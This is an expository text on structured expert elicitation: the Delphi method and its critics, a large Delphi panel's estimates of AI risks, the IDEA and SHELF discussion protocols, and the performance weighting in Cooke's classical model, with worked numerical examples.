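The report stayed secret for about ten years. Dalkey and Helmer (1963), in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, then described the method's aim as "the most reliable opinion consensus of a group of experts". Companies and governments quickly took up the method. Dalkey (1969), in *The Delphi Method*, guessed that well over a hundred studies were under way, planned or recently finished.

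### How the rounds work

After the experts first answer privately, the organisers send everyone an anonymous summary, traditionally the median and the two quartiles, which mark off the middle half of the answers. In *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (1967), Helmer, writing as Helmer-Hirschberg, describes a version with four questionnaires, in which experts outside the middle half either defend their answers or reconsider them. This brings out the arguments for unusual views, but it also gives people with weak opinions a reason to conform, because changing a number is less work than defending it.

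Suppose five experts estimate what percentage of small European firms will pay the ransom after a ransomware attack in 2027.

| Round | Answers | Median | Mean | Highest minus lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5, 10, 20, 40, 80 | 20 | 31 | 75 |
| 2 | 10, 15, 20, 30, 40 | 20 | 23 | 30 |

The range has shrunk by more than half, but the median hasn't moved because no one's estimate crossed it. If the true figure is 50%, the panel's second range excludes it, though the first included it.

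Whether these five people have reached a consensus depends on how the organisers define it. If 80% of answers must be within 20 points of the median, the panel had a consensus in round 1, before anyone saw the others' answers. If 80% must be within 10 points, the panel reached consensus in round 2. If the limit is 5 points, it still hasn't reached one. Organisers who pick the rule after seeing the answers can therefore often choose whether to report a consensus.

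The organizers of a Delphi study also need a rule for when to stop. They can fix the number of rounds in advance, or stop once the panel meets the consensus rule or the answers settle down. Waiting for consensus seems the worst option, because every extra round puts pressure on the remaining dissenters. Delphi's inventors did not insist on agreement. Dalkey's *Delphi* takes the final median as the group's answer and treats some spread around it as normal. The Institute for the Future's *Our Future History* recounts that Helmer also described panels that split into two opinions. According to Dalkey's *Experiments in Group Prediction* (1968), most of the convergence usually happens between the first two rounds, so a fourth questionnaire is rarely worth the experts' time.

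### Variants

In a real-time Delphi, experts log in to a website, see the current summary and change their answers whenever they like, which saves weeks of waiting between rounds. But whoever logs in first can influence everyone who comes later, unless the software hides the summary until each person has answered once. Brown (1968), in *Delphi Process*, had already imagined experts at computer consoles receiving automatic feedback.

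Murray Turoff proposed the policy Delphi in 1970 as a way to bring out the strongest arguments for competing policies. The organisers choose people who disagree and don't try to bring them to agreement. The method suits questions that depend partly on values, such as whether governments should license AI developers.

A "modified Delphi" usually adds a meeting, as in the ransomware study by Murray and colleagues. Researchers also use the label for many other changes, so readers need to check what the organisers did.

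### Whether the second answer is better

Dalkey's team at RAND tested the method on students, mostly from the University of California, Los Angeles. The team asked them almanac questions, such as how many telephones Africa had in 1965, and after each round told them the median and quartiles of the group's answers. Between the first and second rounds, the median became more accurate on 89 questions and less accurate on 51, and stayed the same on 80. It improved on 64% of the questions where it changed, but on only 40% of all the questions, and Dalkey called the overall gain small.

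He also worked out part of the reason. Students who kept their first answers tended to have started closer to the truth than students who changed theirs. When those who changed moved towards the average, they pulled it towards the answers of those who hadn't, and so usually towards the truth.

In the same data, how far a student moved depended much more on the distance to the median than on the distance to the correct answer, so the spread of answers shrank faster than the error did. A narrow spread was a fairly good sign of a small error in the first round but a worse one in the second, because some of the agreement came from people copying the median. A client who sees only the final answers will probably trust them too much.

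Comparisons with ordinary discussion mostly favour Delphi, but the early ones were small:

- Two groups of five graduate students each answered ten questions through discussion and ten through questionnaires. The questionnaire answer was more accurate on 13 of the 20 questions, which could easily be chance.
- In another RAND experiment, 23 people answered 20 questions, saw the medians and answered again. The group's median improved on eight questions and got worse on four. They then discussed the questions in groups of two or three, after which it improved on nine and got worse on eight.
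- Campbell had graduate students forecast 16 economic indices. The Delphi forecasts were more accurate on 13 of them and those from students using any method they liked on two.

Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed the later experiments in *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool* (1999). Delphi beat a simple average of separate answers in 12 studies, lost in two and tied in two. It beat ordinary discussion groups in five, lost in one and tied in two. This is the best general evidence for the method, although a count of wins doesn't show how large the gains were. Many of the experiments used students and simplified procedures, so the results are weaker evidence about specialists answering questions in their own field.

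People might change their answers because they read a good argument or because they see that they are in the minority. Dalkey compared a group that received other people's reasons with one that received only statistics, and the reasons didn't make the answers more accurate. In an experiment that Rowe and Wright published in 1996, people who saw reasons changed their forecasts less often than people who saw statistics, but when they did change them, the forecasts tended to improve. Both results fit the idea that many people follow the majority and a few respond to arguments, which are the better guide. To weaken the pull of the majority, Dalkey suggested telling each person only their own percentile in the group, so that they would know if their answer was unusually high or low but wouldn't have a number to copy.

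### Sackman's attack

RAND also published the best-known criticism of Delphi. Sackman (1974), in *Delphi Assessment*, looked at about 150 studies and judged conventional Delphi against professional standards for questionnaires and experiments. He objected to vague questions, to poorly defined "experts" whose answers often looked like those of laypeople, and to snap judgments on complicated subjects. He thought much of the reported consensus was group suggestion, and he complained that organisers almost never compared the results with outside evidence. He wanted governments and companies to drop conventional Delphi until experiments had shown it worked.

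Sackman acknowledged that he had suggested but not proved that most Delphi results were unreliable. He had examined how organisers ran their studies, but had not systematically checked their forecasts or compared Delphi with other forecasting techniques.

In a 1975 reply, Peter Goldschmidt accepted that many Delphi studies were poor but argued that Sackman had confused bad applications with a bad method. Joseph Coates argued that Delphi is valuable because it makes people think about complex issues, not because it produces a reliable consensus. That is little help to a regulator who needs a probability. The later experiments suggest that the procedure usually improves on a plain average, which partly counters Sackman's criticism. They don't resolve his complaints about vague questions and missing validation, because those depend on each study's design.

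### The 272-expert study

Researchers have used Delphi on AI for several purposes. In 2021, Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues used it to decide which questions about forecasting AI progress deserved more research. The largest attempt to estimate AI risks with Delphi is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), from MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland.

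The organisers recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and ran three rounds, in September, October and November 2025. Of the 272, 214 completed all three. To qualify, people needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial research contributions, and 84% had both. Only nine said they worked for a leading AI company. The 826 invitations that the organisers could track led to 163 completed surveys, a rate of 20%. Other panellists came through a public self-nomination form and professional networks, so a response rate cannot be calculated for them.

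The study covered 24 kinds of risk, from toxic content to AI systems pursuing their own goals. Panellists rated only the areas in which they said they had expertise, so 163 people rated the lack of transparency in AI systems, but only 34 rated environmental harm.

For each risk, every panellist divided 100 points among five levels of harm that might occur by 2030. The organisers described the levels in ten areas, including the two below.

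| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | None or minor injuries | Under $10,000 |
| Minor | Worse injuries, but no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more |

Panellists did this twice, once for each of two scenarios. In the "business as usual" scenario, governments and organisations add no new protections specific to AI. In the "pragmatic mitigations" scenario, they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. After each round, the organisers showed the panel histograms of the answers, summaries of the comments and the anonymous comments themselves.

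Under business as usual, the average probability of a catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With mitigations, five risks stayed above 10%, and all 24 were at 5% or more. The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity.

| Risk | Raters | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | With mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
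| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| False information | 71 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | Between 5% and 10% |

The panel also rated who is exposed to each risk and who should deal with it. It rated AI users and members of the public as the most vulnerable. It assigned the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governance bodies, such as regulators.

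### What "at least a 10% chance of catastrophe" means

In this study, "catastrophe" included outcomes without mass death, such as a loss of $100 billion, a "total surveillance state" or the global collapse of democracy. The money threshold is much less serious than the death threshold, since $100 billion divided by a million deaths is $100,000 per life, about a hundredth of the value that US regulators typically use. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds may not be equivalent and that experts may have concentrated on whichever was easiest to picture.

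The financial threshold is also ambiguous. One panellist wrote that even with mitigations it would be hard to keep the cost of discrimination by AI below $20 billion a year, which adds up to $100 billion over five years. Someone who counts the cumulative total could call this a catastrophe, but someone looking for a single disaster would not. Another panellist asked whether to count all the harm an AI system causes or only the harm beyond what would have happened without it. The all-knowing observer in the clairvoyance test would have to ask the same questions. A $50 billion loss doesn't fit any level, because the organisers raised the bottom of the top level from $10 billion to $100 billion after a pilot test and left a gap below it.

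The 10% figure is also a mean, so a few high answers could have produced it even if most of the panel thought a catastrophe was very unlikely. This is a real concern because Saeri and colleagues report that experts disagreed sharply about how likely the worst outcomes are. Other researchers should be able to calculate medians from the published data, which would be useful to report alongside the mean.

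It would also be wrong to add the risks up. If the 18 risks each had exactly a 10% chance and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. But the organisers didn't ask about that chance, and they warn that the catastrophes are probably correlated. Some categories also overlap, so an AI-assisted bioweapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. In Burnham's *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, Peter Slattery, one of the organisers, describes competitive dynamics as a risk that creates other risks, so the same disaster could also appear in that row of the table above.

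Saeri and colleagues say that specialists may be especially worried about their own subject, and that people who volunteer for a study of AI risk may be more worried than those who don't. They checked the ranking by asking everyone to choose three top concerns from the full list. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 27% and power centralisation second with 24%, which broadly fits the severity ratings. But overreliance on AI came eighth on this question and twentieth by severity. The two questions measure different things, so the difference doesn't show that specialists exaggerated or played down any particular risk.

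Comparisons with other forecasts don't show whether the panel's estimates are too high. The organisers say the estimates are within an order of magnitude of those on forecasting platforms, but that would be true of a 10% estimate even if the right figure were 1%. Tournament forecasters gave far lower probabilities, but for much larger catastrophes.

In a footnote, Saeri and colleagues say that the figures summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated real-world frequencies. They add that 10% is only a reference level and that small changes to the definitions could move a risk across it. Slattery told Burnham, "We're not saying these things are definitely going to happen." The public version, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, is less careful. One heading states that 18 risk domains "carry" at least a 10% probability, although the text below it attributes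 the judgment to experts. The page also argues that most risk frameworks would treat such a probability as intolerable. That argument holds only if the 10% is roughly right, and the study has no evidence on that.

### Whether the panel changed its mind

Researchers run a Delphi instead of a survey so that experts can learn from each other, so it matters how far the estimates move between rounds. Saeri and colleagues published 14 supplements, but none is about this movement, so readers can't tell from the published results whether the second and third rounds changed the 18 of 24.

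Some panellists clearly did reconsider. One raised the responsibility rating for governance bodies "after further reflection", and others argued with comments from earlier rounds. But in later rounds the organisers filled in each person's previous answers, which saved time on a very long questionnaire but also made leaving an answer unchanged the easiest choice. If the estimates barely moved, the result is close to that of a one-off survey with good written comments. If they moved a lot, readers would need to know whether people had moved towards the average or towards the better arguments.

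The organisers set no consensus rule for severity, which seems right for a question answered with a distribution. For vulnerability and responsibility, consensus required at least 90% of ratings to be within one point of the median on a five-point scale. The main paper says that more than 60% also had to equal the median, while a supplement gives this threshold as 50%.

Under this rule, 81% of the "extremely vulnerable" ratings reached consensus, compared with 14% of the "moderately vulnerable" ones. Saeri and colleagues conclude that experts agree most about who is highly vulnerable, but part of that pattern comes from the scale. If the median is 5 out of 5, at least half the panel must have answered 5, which is already most of the agreement the rule requires. A median of 3 doesn't guarantee this, because answers can spread in both directions.

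The comparison between the two scenarios is probably more dependable than either set of probabilities, because the same people answered both questions on the same scale. Average severity was lower with "pragmatic mitigations" for all 24 risks, by 0.36 to 0.53 points out of 5. A panellist who exaggerates every danger may still judge correctly that precautions would help. The size of the drop is harder to interpret, because the organisers deliberately left "pragmatic mitigations" vague and panellists may have imagined quite different policies.

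The ranking is less reliable. The top three risks tie on average severity at 3.49, and the intervals in the table overlap heavily. Different experts also rated different risks, so a gap between two risks may come from differences between the raters. A government could reasonably use the study to decide which risks to examine first, but it would need to ask experts more precise questions before using any of the percentages in a cost-benefit calculation.

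## Running a facilitated discussion: the IDEA protocol and the Sheffield framework

One panellist in the 272-expert Delphi asked in writing whether to count all the harm an AI system causes or only the extra harm. In a facilitated discussion, the panel can settle a question like that before anyone answers again. The IDEA protocol and the Sheffield framework (SHELF) both include such a discussion, but only a SHELF facilitator then asks the experts to agree on one distribution.

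### The IDEA cycle

Researchers at the University of Melbourne and their colleagues assembled IDEA mostly from parts of older protocols while working on Australian biosecurity and conservation problems. They refined it in a forecasting tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, started in 2011. A typical question was whether Turkey would release the Kurdish leader Abdullah Öcalan before 1 April 2013. *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process* describes how its authors have since used IDEA to judge the credibility of published research.

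In the "investigate" step of the Great Barrier Reef study, for example, participants had two weeks to look for evidence and privately answer 14 questions, such as the number of starfish that divers would count on a particular reef. Each participant chose a code name.

The facilitator then divided the 76 people who had answered into eight random groups. Each group received an anonymized graph of its members' answers, along with everyone's comments. Over the next ten days, the groups discussed the questions by email. On the starfish question, the facilitator asked people with especially low or high answers to explain their reasoning. One participant replied that 60 had been a mistake and changed it to 0.6. Another had misremembered where the reef was. Two other questions turned out to be ambiguous, so the facilitator clarified them.

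The discussion in an IDEA group is meant to clear up misunderstandings and bring out evidence that some members haven't seen. Members don't have to agree, and everyone answers again in private afterward, so a junior expert can reject a senior colleague's argument without having to say so.

In the last step, the analyst combines the second answers. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* averaged each group's best estimates, lower limits and upper limits separately. This method is simple, but it can hide disagreement. If one expert's 80% range for a firm's recovery time is 10 to 20 days and another's is 50 to 60, averaging the limits gives 30 to 40 days, a range that both experts think is unlikely to contain the truth. Averaging their full probability distributions would put about half the probability near each expert's range. Readers of an IDEA study should therefore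 look at the individual answers as well as the average.

### How much the second answers improve

Of the 76 people in the reef study, 58 completed the second round. The researchers could score 13 of the questions, and the table shows the main results. An error score of 0 is perfect, and about 0.3 is the worst possible.

| Measure | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Median participant's error score | 0.042 | 0.035 |
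| Median group's error score | 0.031 | 0.027 |
| Share of a typical group's 80% ranges that contained the truth | 69% | 77% |
| Typical width of a group's ranges, as a share of the full span of answers | 20% | 20% |

The groups' ranges contained the truth more often without becoming wider, so the improvement didn't come from extra caution. But it was small, because with 13 questions, eight percentage points is one more correct range per group. Four groups gained a correct range, one lost one, and the rest stayed the same.

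Participants were reluctant to change their minds. The typical person changed three best estimates and seven ranges. Of the 44 people who changed at least one best estimate, 36 became more accurate overall and eight less accurate. About two thirds of a typical person's changes were in the right direction.

The groups' averages improved less consistently. When a group's best estimate changed, it moved closer to the truth only 52% of the time. Six of the eight groups still became more accurate overall, so their gains must have been larger than their losses. Discussion probably helped most by catching a few big mistakes, like the answer of 60 starfish. It is likely to help less when the questions are already clear and the experts have all read the same evidence.

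In *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*, Hanea, Burgman and colleagues analysed four years of forecasts from the tournament, made by 150 participants on 155 questions. They used the Brier score, which is based on the squared gap between a forecast probability and the outcome, so lower scores are better. Most people who changed their forecasts improved their average score. People who commented more, and who shared or read more material, also had better scores. That might be because discussion helps, or because keen participants research the questions more thoroughly anyway.

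Participants also gave narrower ranges after discussion, but those who gave narrower ranges were not clearly more accurate. Confidence had little to do with how active people were in the discussion, so Hanea and colleagues suspect that it rose because participants had seen each other's ranges. A client shouldn't treat a panel's growing confidence as evidence that it has learned something.

Neither study had a control group that answered twice without discussion, so some of the improvement may have come from answering a second time. In an earlier analysis of the tournament, *Investigate Discuss Estimate Aggregate for structured expert judgement*, Hanea, McBride and colleagues (2017) report that IDEA performed well against an equally weighted average and a prediction market, in which people bet on outcomes. However, some of their results were not statistically significant.

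In the tournament data, the correlation between participants' answers was about the same before and after they talked. This is evidence, at least for groups that don't have to agree, against critics' worry that discussion makes experts' errors more alike. If it did, averaging would cancel out fewer of those errors.

### SHELF, from dossier to agreed curve

Tony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley developed SHELF at the University of Sheffield as a package of documents, templates and software. They originally designed it for single uncertain quantities (Gosling 2018, *SHELF*). Health economists have adapted it to estimate how long patients will live, as in NICE DSU's *Expert Elicitation for Long-Term Survival Outcomes*.

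O'Hagan recommends a panel of four to eight people who will listen to each other. He advises against inviting anyone who will automatically defer to another member. If an eminent expert is unlikely to change their mind, the organisers can instead ask them for a written submission for the panel to consider.

Before the workshop, the organisers compile an evidence dossier and ask the experts to add anything missing. People tend to rely on the evidence that comes to mind most easily, often recent work or their own, and having the dossier in front of them makes the rest harder to overlook. The organisers of the reef study, by contrast, supplied past data only where they thought a question would be unclear without it, because experts can anchor on background figures.

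Suppose a panel of three wants to estimate the average number of days small European firms will take to recover from ransomware attacks in 2027. Each expert first writes down a plausible range in private. The facilitator asks them to imagine a report that the true figure is just outside their range, and to widen the range if they would believe the report. They then give a median and two quartiles, which divide the possible values into four equally likely parts. O'Hagan prefers quartiles to 5% and 95% quantiles because he doubts that people can judge such small probabilities.

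| Expert | Plausible range (days) | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 to 45 | 18 | 22 | 27 |
| B | 15 to 90 | 30 | 38 | 48 |
| C | 12 to 150 | 35 | 53 | 80 |

The software fits a curve to each expert's answers, and the facilitator shows the panel all three curves together. The experts then explain their reasons. A has relied on insurance claims, and B points out that insured firms probably have better backups than most. C has counted the days until a firm has rebuilt every computer, but the agreed definition only counts the days until the firm can trade normally. A and C now both have a reason to revise their answers.

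The facilitator asks the experts to say what a rational impartial observer, known as RIO, might reasonably believe after seeing their answers and hearing the discussion. The observer would see some merit in each expert's view but find some arguments more convincing than others. The experts themselves don't have to hold the same opinion.

For this stage, O'Hagan recommends a different kind of question, in which the facilitator picks three values and asks what probability RIO would give to the truth lying below each one. If the facilitator asked for RIO's median, the experts might just haggle over a number between 22 and 53. The facilitator also avoids any value that seems likely to get an answer of 50%, because that answer is too easy to give without thinking.

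Suppose the panel agrees on a 20% chance of less than 25 days, a 45% chance of less than 35 and an 80% chance of less than 55. A lognormal curve fits these answers almost exactly and has a median of 37 days. The next table compares this curve with a plain average of the three private curves, each also assumed to be lognormal.

| Recovery time | Average of the private curves | Agreed curve |
|---|---|---|
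| Under 25 days | 30% | 20% |
| Under 35 days | 53% | 45% |
| Over 55 days | 21% | 20% |
| Over 80 days | 9% | 5% |

The panel has become more confident that the answer isn't extreme, which is reasonable here because A and C both found problems with their first answers. If nobody gives a good reason for such a shift, the facilitator should suspect groupthink and challenge the result. The facilitator should also tell the panel what the curve implies, such as the 5% chance of more than 80 days, and let them revise their answers.

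O'Hagan's own example shows why the written record matters. In July 2014, he ran a workshop for a British government project on future demand for health care. Five experts estimated how the rate of long-term illness among people aged 85 and over would change by 2035. They agreed on a 20% chance that it would rise by more than 4%, although four of them had privately put the chance at 25% or more. In *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, O'Hagan says that the experts, when questioned, had reasons for keeping the lower figure. But the record doesn't include the challenge or their reasons, and he accepts that readers will wonder whether the answer is fully defensible.

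### The facilitator's work

A SHELF facilitator has to keep the discussion going as long as it produces new ideas and stop it when people start repeating themselves. Senior or talkative members can easily dominate, as can two people who share a view. O'Hagan reminds facilitators that an argument isn't twice as good because two people make it. The facilitator should draw out quieter members, stop aggressive exchanges and summarise the main disagreements so that the panel can correct the summary.

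IDEA's private second answers give some protection against a weak facilitator. But anonymity is hard to maintain in person, since anyone who defends an unusual estimate probably reveals that it is theirs. Some people may stay quiet to avoid that, and then the group doesn't hear their reasons.

A facilitator can also bias answers by mentioning a number too early. O'Hagan tested this on about 180 people over ten training courses. He asked for the chance that the 2011 census had counted more than 8 million Muslims in England and Wales, and the chance of more than 2 million. People who saw the 8 million question first gave higher probabilities for both, on average. SHELF's recommended methods therefore let experts produce their own numbers in the private round. By the group round, the panel has already heard so many figures that three more from the facilitator probably won't matter much.

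Fatigue limits how much a panel can do. Discussing a single quantity can take hours. The 2014 panel spent the morning on training and evidence and produced three distributions by the end of the day. A few days later, the organisers sent a questionnaire about alternative scenarios. Working by email spreads the effort over a longer period, but people drop out. Most of the 18 people who left the reef study between rounds said they had taken on too much. Its organisers recommend recruiting 10 to 12 people per group to allow for dropouts.

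When the list of quantities is long, organisers can start with a rough estimate and a likely range for each. They run the risk model with every quantity at its rough estimate, then rerun it with one quantity at a time moved to each end of its range. The panel needs to discuss only the quantities that noticeably change the result.

SHELF's developers give somewhat inconsistent advice about who can facilitate. According to SHELF's website, an untrained person who carefully follows the documentation should be able to run a competent elicitation. In his 2019 article, O'Hagan says the facilitator must have expertise in elicitation and know SHELF well. The second view seems safer, because even O'Hagan left a gap in his record.

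### Averaging or agreeing

| | IDEA | SHELF |
|---|---|---|
| Final result | An average of private answers | One distribution that the panel agrees on |
| Individual answers on record | Before and after discussion | Before discussion only |
| Reasons on record | Participants' comments | A summary of the discussion, without names |
| Test against known answers | Optional seed questions | None built in |

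O'Hagan favours behavioural aggregation because he thinks it makes better use of what the experts know. They have heard the arguments, so they are best placed to judge which ones should count. A formula can't make that judgment, so an equally weighted average gives expert A's private curve the same influence even if A relied on the wrong data. IDEA partly avoids this problem, because A can correct the mistake before the analyst takes the average.

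His question about whose beliefs the result represents also matters in practice when a model has several inputs. A SHELF panel can decide whether RIO would treat two quantities as independent, whereas if a formula combines the experts' judgements, the organisers have to make that assumption themselves.

Cooke objects to leaving the final answer to negotiation. Hemming, Hanea and colleagues list the four principles behind his classical model in *Weighting and Aggregating Expert Ecological Judgements*: accountability, empirical control, neutrality and fairness. SHELF's templates provide a good deal of accountability, but its weak point is empirical control, because no step checks the panel's judgment against known facts. Another panel with the same dossier might agree on a quite different curve, and the client couldn't tell which to trust. In Cooke's approach, the participants usually agree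 in advance to use whichever way of combining their answers scores best on the seed questions.

Bolger and Rowe recommended behavioural aggregation as an alternative to the classical model. Hanea and colleagues, who study IDEA, agree that discussion is valuable, but they think that aiming for consensus makes the result harder to verify and reproduce, and encourages overconfidence. Their own data can't settle this, because the IDEA groups in the tournament never had to agree on a number.

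O'Hagan's panels have always agreed on RIO's view. This could be because the imaginary observer helps people set aside their own positions, or because experts find it easier to go along with a group at the end of a long day. SHELF's records don't show which explanation is right, because the experts don't give private answers after the discussion.

Once a SHELF panel has agreed on a curve, organisers could ask each expert to privately write down a final median and quartiles, which would take little extra effort. The client would then see how much disagreement remained, and the analyst could compare the agreed curve with an average of the final answers. The experts could also answer some seed questions during training, which would give SHELF the outside check that Cooke wants.

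IDEA is the more practical choice for most AI risk models. Murray and colleagues use it for theirs, and their small-firm ransomware model requires 50 sets of estimates from each expert. A SHELF panel working at the 2014 workshop's pace of three distributions a day would need 17 days to complete them. SHELF makes more sense for the one or two quantities that affect the result most, especially if the experts disagree because each knows a different part of the evidence.

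## Scoring experts on questions with known answers: Cooke's classical model

Unlike SHELF, Cooke's classical model tests experts on seed questions, which have known answers. It then weights each expert's answers to the target questions according to their scores on the seed questions.

Cooke treats each expert as a statistical hypothesis. An expert who gives 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for many quantities has in effect predicted how often the true values will fall into each of the four resulting intervals. An analyst can test this prediction much like testing whether a die is fair. Cooke and Goossens (2008), in *TU Delft expert judgment data base*, trace the model's name to this similarity with classical hypothesis tests.

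### Choosing the seed questions

A good seed question draws on the same knowledge as the target question, which might be the number of *Salmonella* infections in each Dutch province next year. Hanea and Nane sort seed questions by whether they come from the target's own field or an adjacent one, and by whether the answer appears after the elicitation (prediction) or already exists (retrodiction).

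| | Prediction | Retrodiction |
|---|---|---|
| Same field | Infections in the provinces this year, from a report due next month (most desirable) | Infections in the provinces last year, from a confidential report (reasonable) |
| Adjacent field | Infections with another bacterium this year, from a report due next month (reasonable) | Infections with another bacterium last year, from a confidential report (last resort) |

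Experts can't look up or remember the answer to a prediction, but they might for a retrodiction. Organisers therefore have to keep the answers to retrodictions out of the briefing documents, and Hanea and Nane want a facilitator present, at least by video, while the experts answer. Sometimes data exist only in an adjacent field. When a parasite appeared in an oyster species it had not infected before, organisers used seed questions about that parasite in another oyster species and about a related parasite in the newly infected species.

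General-knowledge questions are a poor substitute for seed questions from the expert's own field. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, cite a 1988 study in which performance on almanac questions did not predict performance in that field. Seeds from the right field can fail too, and Cooke and Goossens call those in a study of space debris unsuccessful. The organisers asked how many tracked pieces had entered orbit in various years between 1961 and 1986. The experts didn't know the yearly figures and assumed steady growth, but the true numbers rose and fell almost at random.

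Cooke originally recommended eight to ten seed questions, and most studies use about ten. Hanea and Nane now recommend at least 15 if the experts have a full day and no more than 35 target questions.

The model assumes that people who do well on the seeds will also do well on the targets. In the interview *Building on Foundations* (2021), Cooke asks doubters whether they would give two experts equal weight on the targets if one had been accurate and precise on the seeds and the other wildly overconfident. He concedes that if they would, the seeds don't serve their purpose. This question is a good test of whether a client will accept the weights, but only data can show whether the weights improve the answers. Researchers have tried to test that by holding some seeds back.

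### Scoring statistical accuracy

Let N be the number of seed questions. For one expert, let s₁, s₂, s₃ and s₄ be the shares of true answers that fell below her 5% quantile, between her 5% and 50% quantiles, between her 50% and 95% quantiles, and above her 95% quantile. The shares she should expect are p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05). The relative information D measures how far the actual shares are from the expected ones:

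D = s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and a term with a share of zero counts as zero. D is zero if the shares match exactly and grows as they diverge.

Even a perfectly calibrated expert will rarely match the expected shares on a few questions, so the analyst has to allow for luck. If the expert's probabilities are right and the questions are independent, 2N × D approximately follows a standard curve, the chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. (There are three because the four shares must add up to 1.) Statistical accuracy, C, is the probability of a mismatch at least as large as the one observed:

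C = P(χ² ≥ 2N × D)

C is therefore a p-value. It runs from 0 to 1, and a score near 0 means that a well-calibrated expert would be unlikely to miss this badly by chance.

Suppose experts A and B each answer ten seed questions. The table shows where the true answers fell.

| | Below 5% quantile | 5% to 50% | 50% to 95% | Above 95% quantile | 2N × D | Accuracy (C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | | |
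| Expert A | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 10.6 | 0.014 |
| Expert B | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 2.1 | 0.55 |

For A, D is 0.3 ln(6) + 0.3 ln(0.67) + 0.2 ln(0.44) + 0.2 ln(4) = 0.53, and multiplying by 20 gives 10.6. Half the true answers fell outside A's ranges, when only one in ten should have. If A's probabilities were right, a result this bad would happen about 1.4% of the time. B's result would not be unusual if B's probabilities were right.

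### Scoring information

An expert could avoid misses by giving enormous ranges, so the model also has an information score, K, for how concentrated the answers are. The analyst compares each expert's distribution with a flat background over the range of plausible values. Let r₁ to r₄ be the fractions of that range that lie in the expert's four intervals. For one question:

K = 0.05 ln(0.05/r₁) + 0.45 ln(0.45/r₂) + 0.45 ln(0.45/r₃) + 0.05 ln(0.05/r₄)

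Suppose the analyst asks A what percentage of small European firms hit by ransomware in 2027 will pay the ransom, and A gives quantiles of 10, 14 and 18. On a range from 0 to 100, the four fractions are 0.10, 0.04, 0.04 and 0.82, and A's K is 2.0. If B gives 20, 32 and 44, B's K is 1.0. The analyst averages K over all the seeds to get each expert's overall score.

K doesn't depend on the true answer, except that the background range for a seed has to include it. It measures how concentrated an expert's probability is, not exactly how wide their range is. In an example from Hanea and Nane, quantiles of 15, 17 and 75 score about the same as 40, 50 and 60, because the first expert puts 45% of the probability between 15 and 17. When the panel's answers span more than about four orders of magnitude, analysts usually make the background flat on a logarithmic scale instead.

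Information scores from different studies aren't comparable, because the background range for most quantities depends on the whole panel's answers. Accuracy scores can be compared across studies if the analyst adjusts for different numbers of seed questions.

### Turning the scores into weights

An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, provided that accuracy reaches a cut-off, α:

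weight ∝ C × K if C ≥ α, and 0 otherwise

Suppose A's average information score on the seed questions is 2 and B's is 1. Without a cut-off, A scores 0.014 × 2 = 0.028 and B scores 0.55 × 1 = 0.55, so B gets about 95% of the weight and A gets about 5%. With a cut-off of 0.05, B would get all the weight.

The theory of proper scoring rules, which are scores that experts maximise, on average, by stating what they really believe, requires a cut-off but doesn't give its value. *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment* (Cooke, 2022) describes three ways to choose one, including using a conventional threshold such as 0.05 or 0.01 and setting the cut-off low enough to include everyone.

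The third option, suggested by Simon French, produces optimised weights. The analyst tries each expert's accuracy score as the cut-off in turn, combines the remaining experts' distributions on every seed, and scores the combination as if it were another expert. The analyst then uses the cut-off that gives the combination the highest product of accuracy and information.

Weights can also be global or specific to each question. Global weights use an expert's average information score, so they are the same for every question. Item weights use the expert's information score on each question. Suppose two experts have the same accuracy and the same average information, but on one question the first scores 1.5 for information and the second 0.5. Global weights split that question 50:50, while item weights split it 75:25. With item weights, an expert who knows little about a question can reduce her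 influence on it by giving a wide range. This helps only if experts can tell which questions they know less about. Cooke has only anecdotal evidence that training improves this ability.

The next table shows A's and B's combined answers to the ransom question. The analyst averages the two distributions, not the quantiles. Item and global weights are the same here because each expert's information score on this question equals that expert's average.

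| | 5% quantile | Median | 95% quantile | Chance that under 20% of firms pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 10 | 14 | 18 | 95% |
| Expert B | 20 | 32 | 44 | 5% |
| Equal weights | 10 | 20 | 44 | 50% |
| Performance weights | 13 | 31 | 44 | 9% |

With equal weights, the median falls in the gap between the two experts' ranges, at a value both consider unlikely. With performance weights, the result is close to B's view, but A's 5% weight still nearly doubles the chance of a figure under 20%.

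### Why one or two people often get all the weight

Accuracy scores fall quickly as misses accumulate. Colson and Cooke give a simplified version of the test that counts only how many of ten true answers fall outside an expert's 90% ranges. The p-value is 0.07 for three misses, 0.01 for four and 0.002 for five. Information changes much more slowly because it depends on a logarithm. If B halved the width of the range on the ransom question, K would rise only from 1.0 to 1.6. With an accuracy of 0.014, A would need ranges about a billion billion times narrower to match B's weight.

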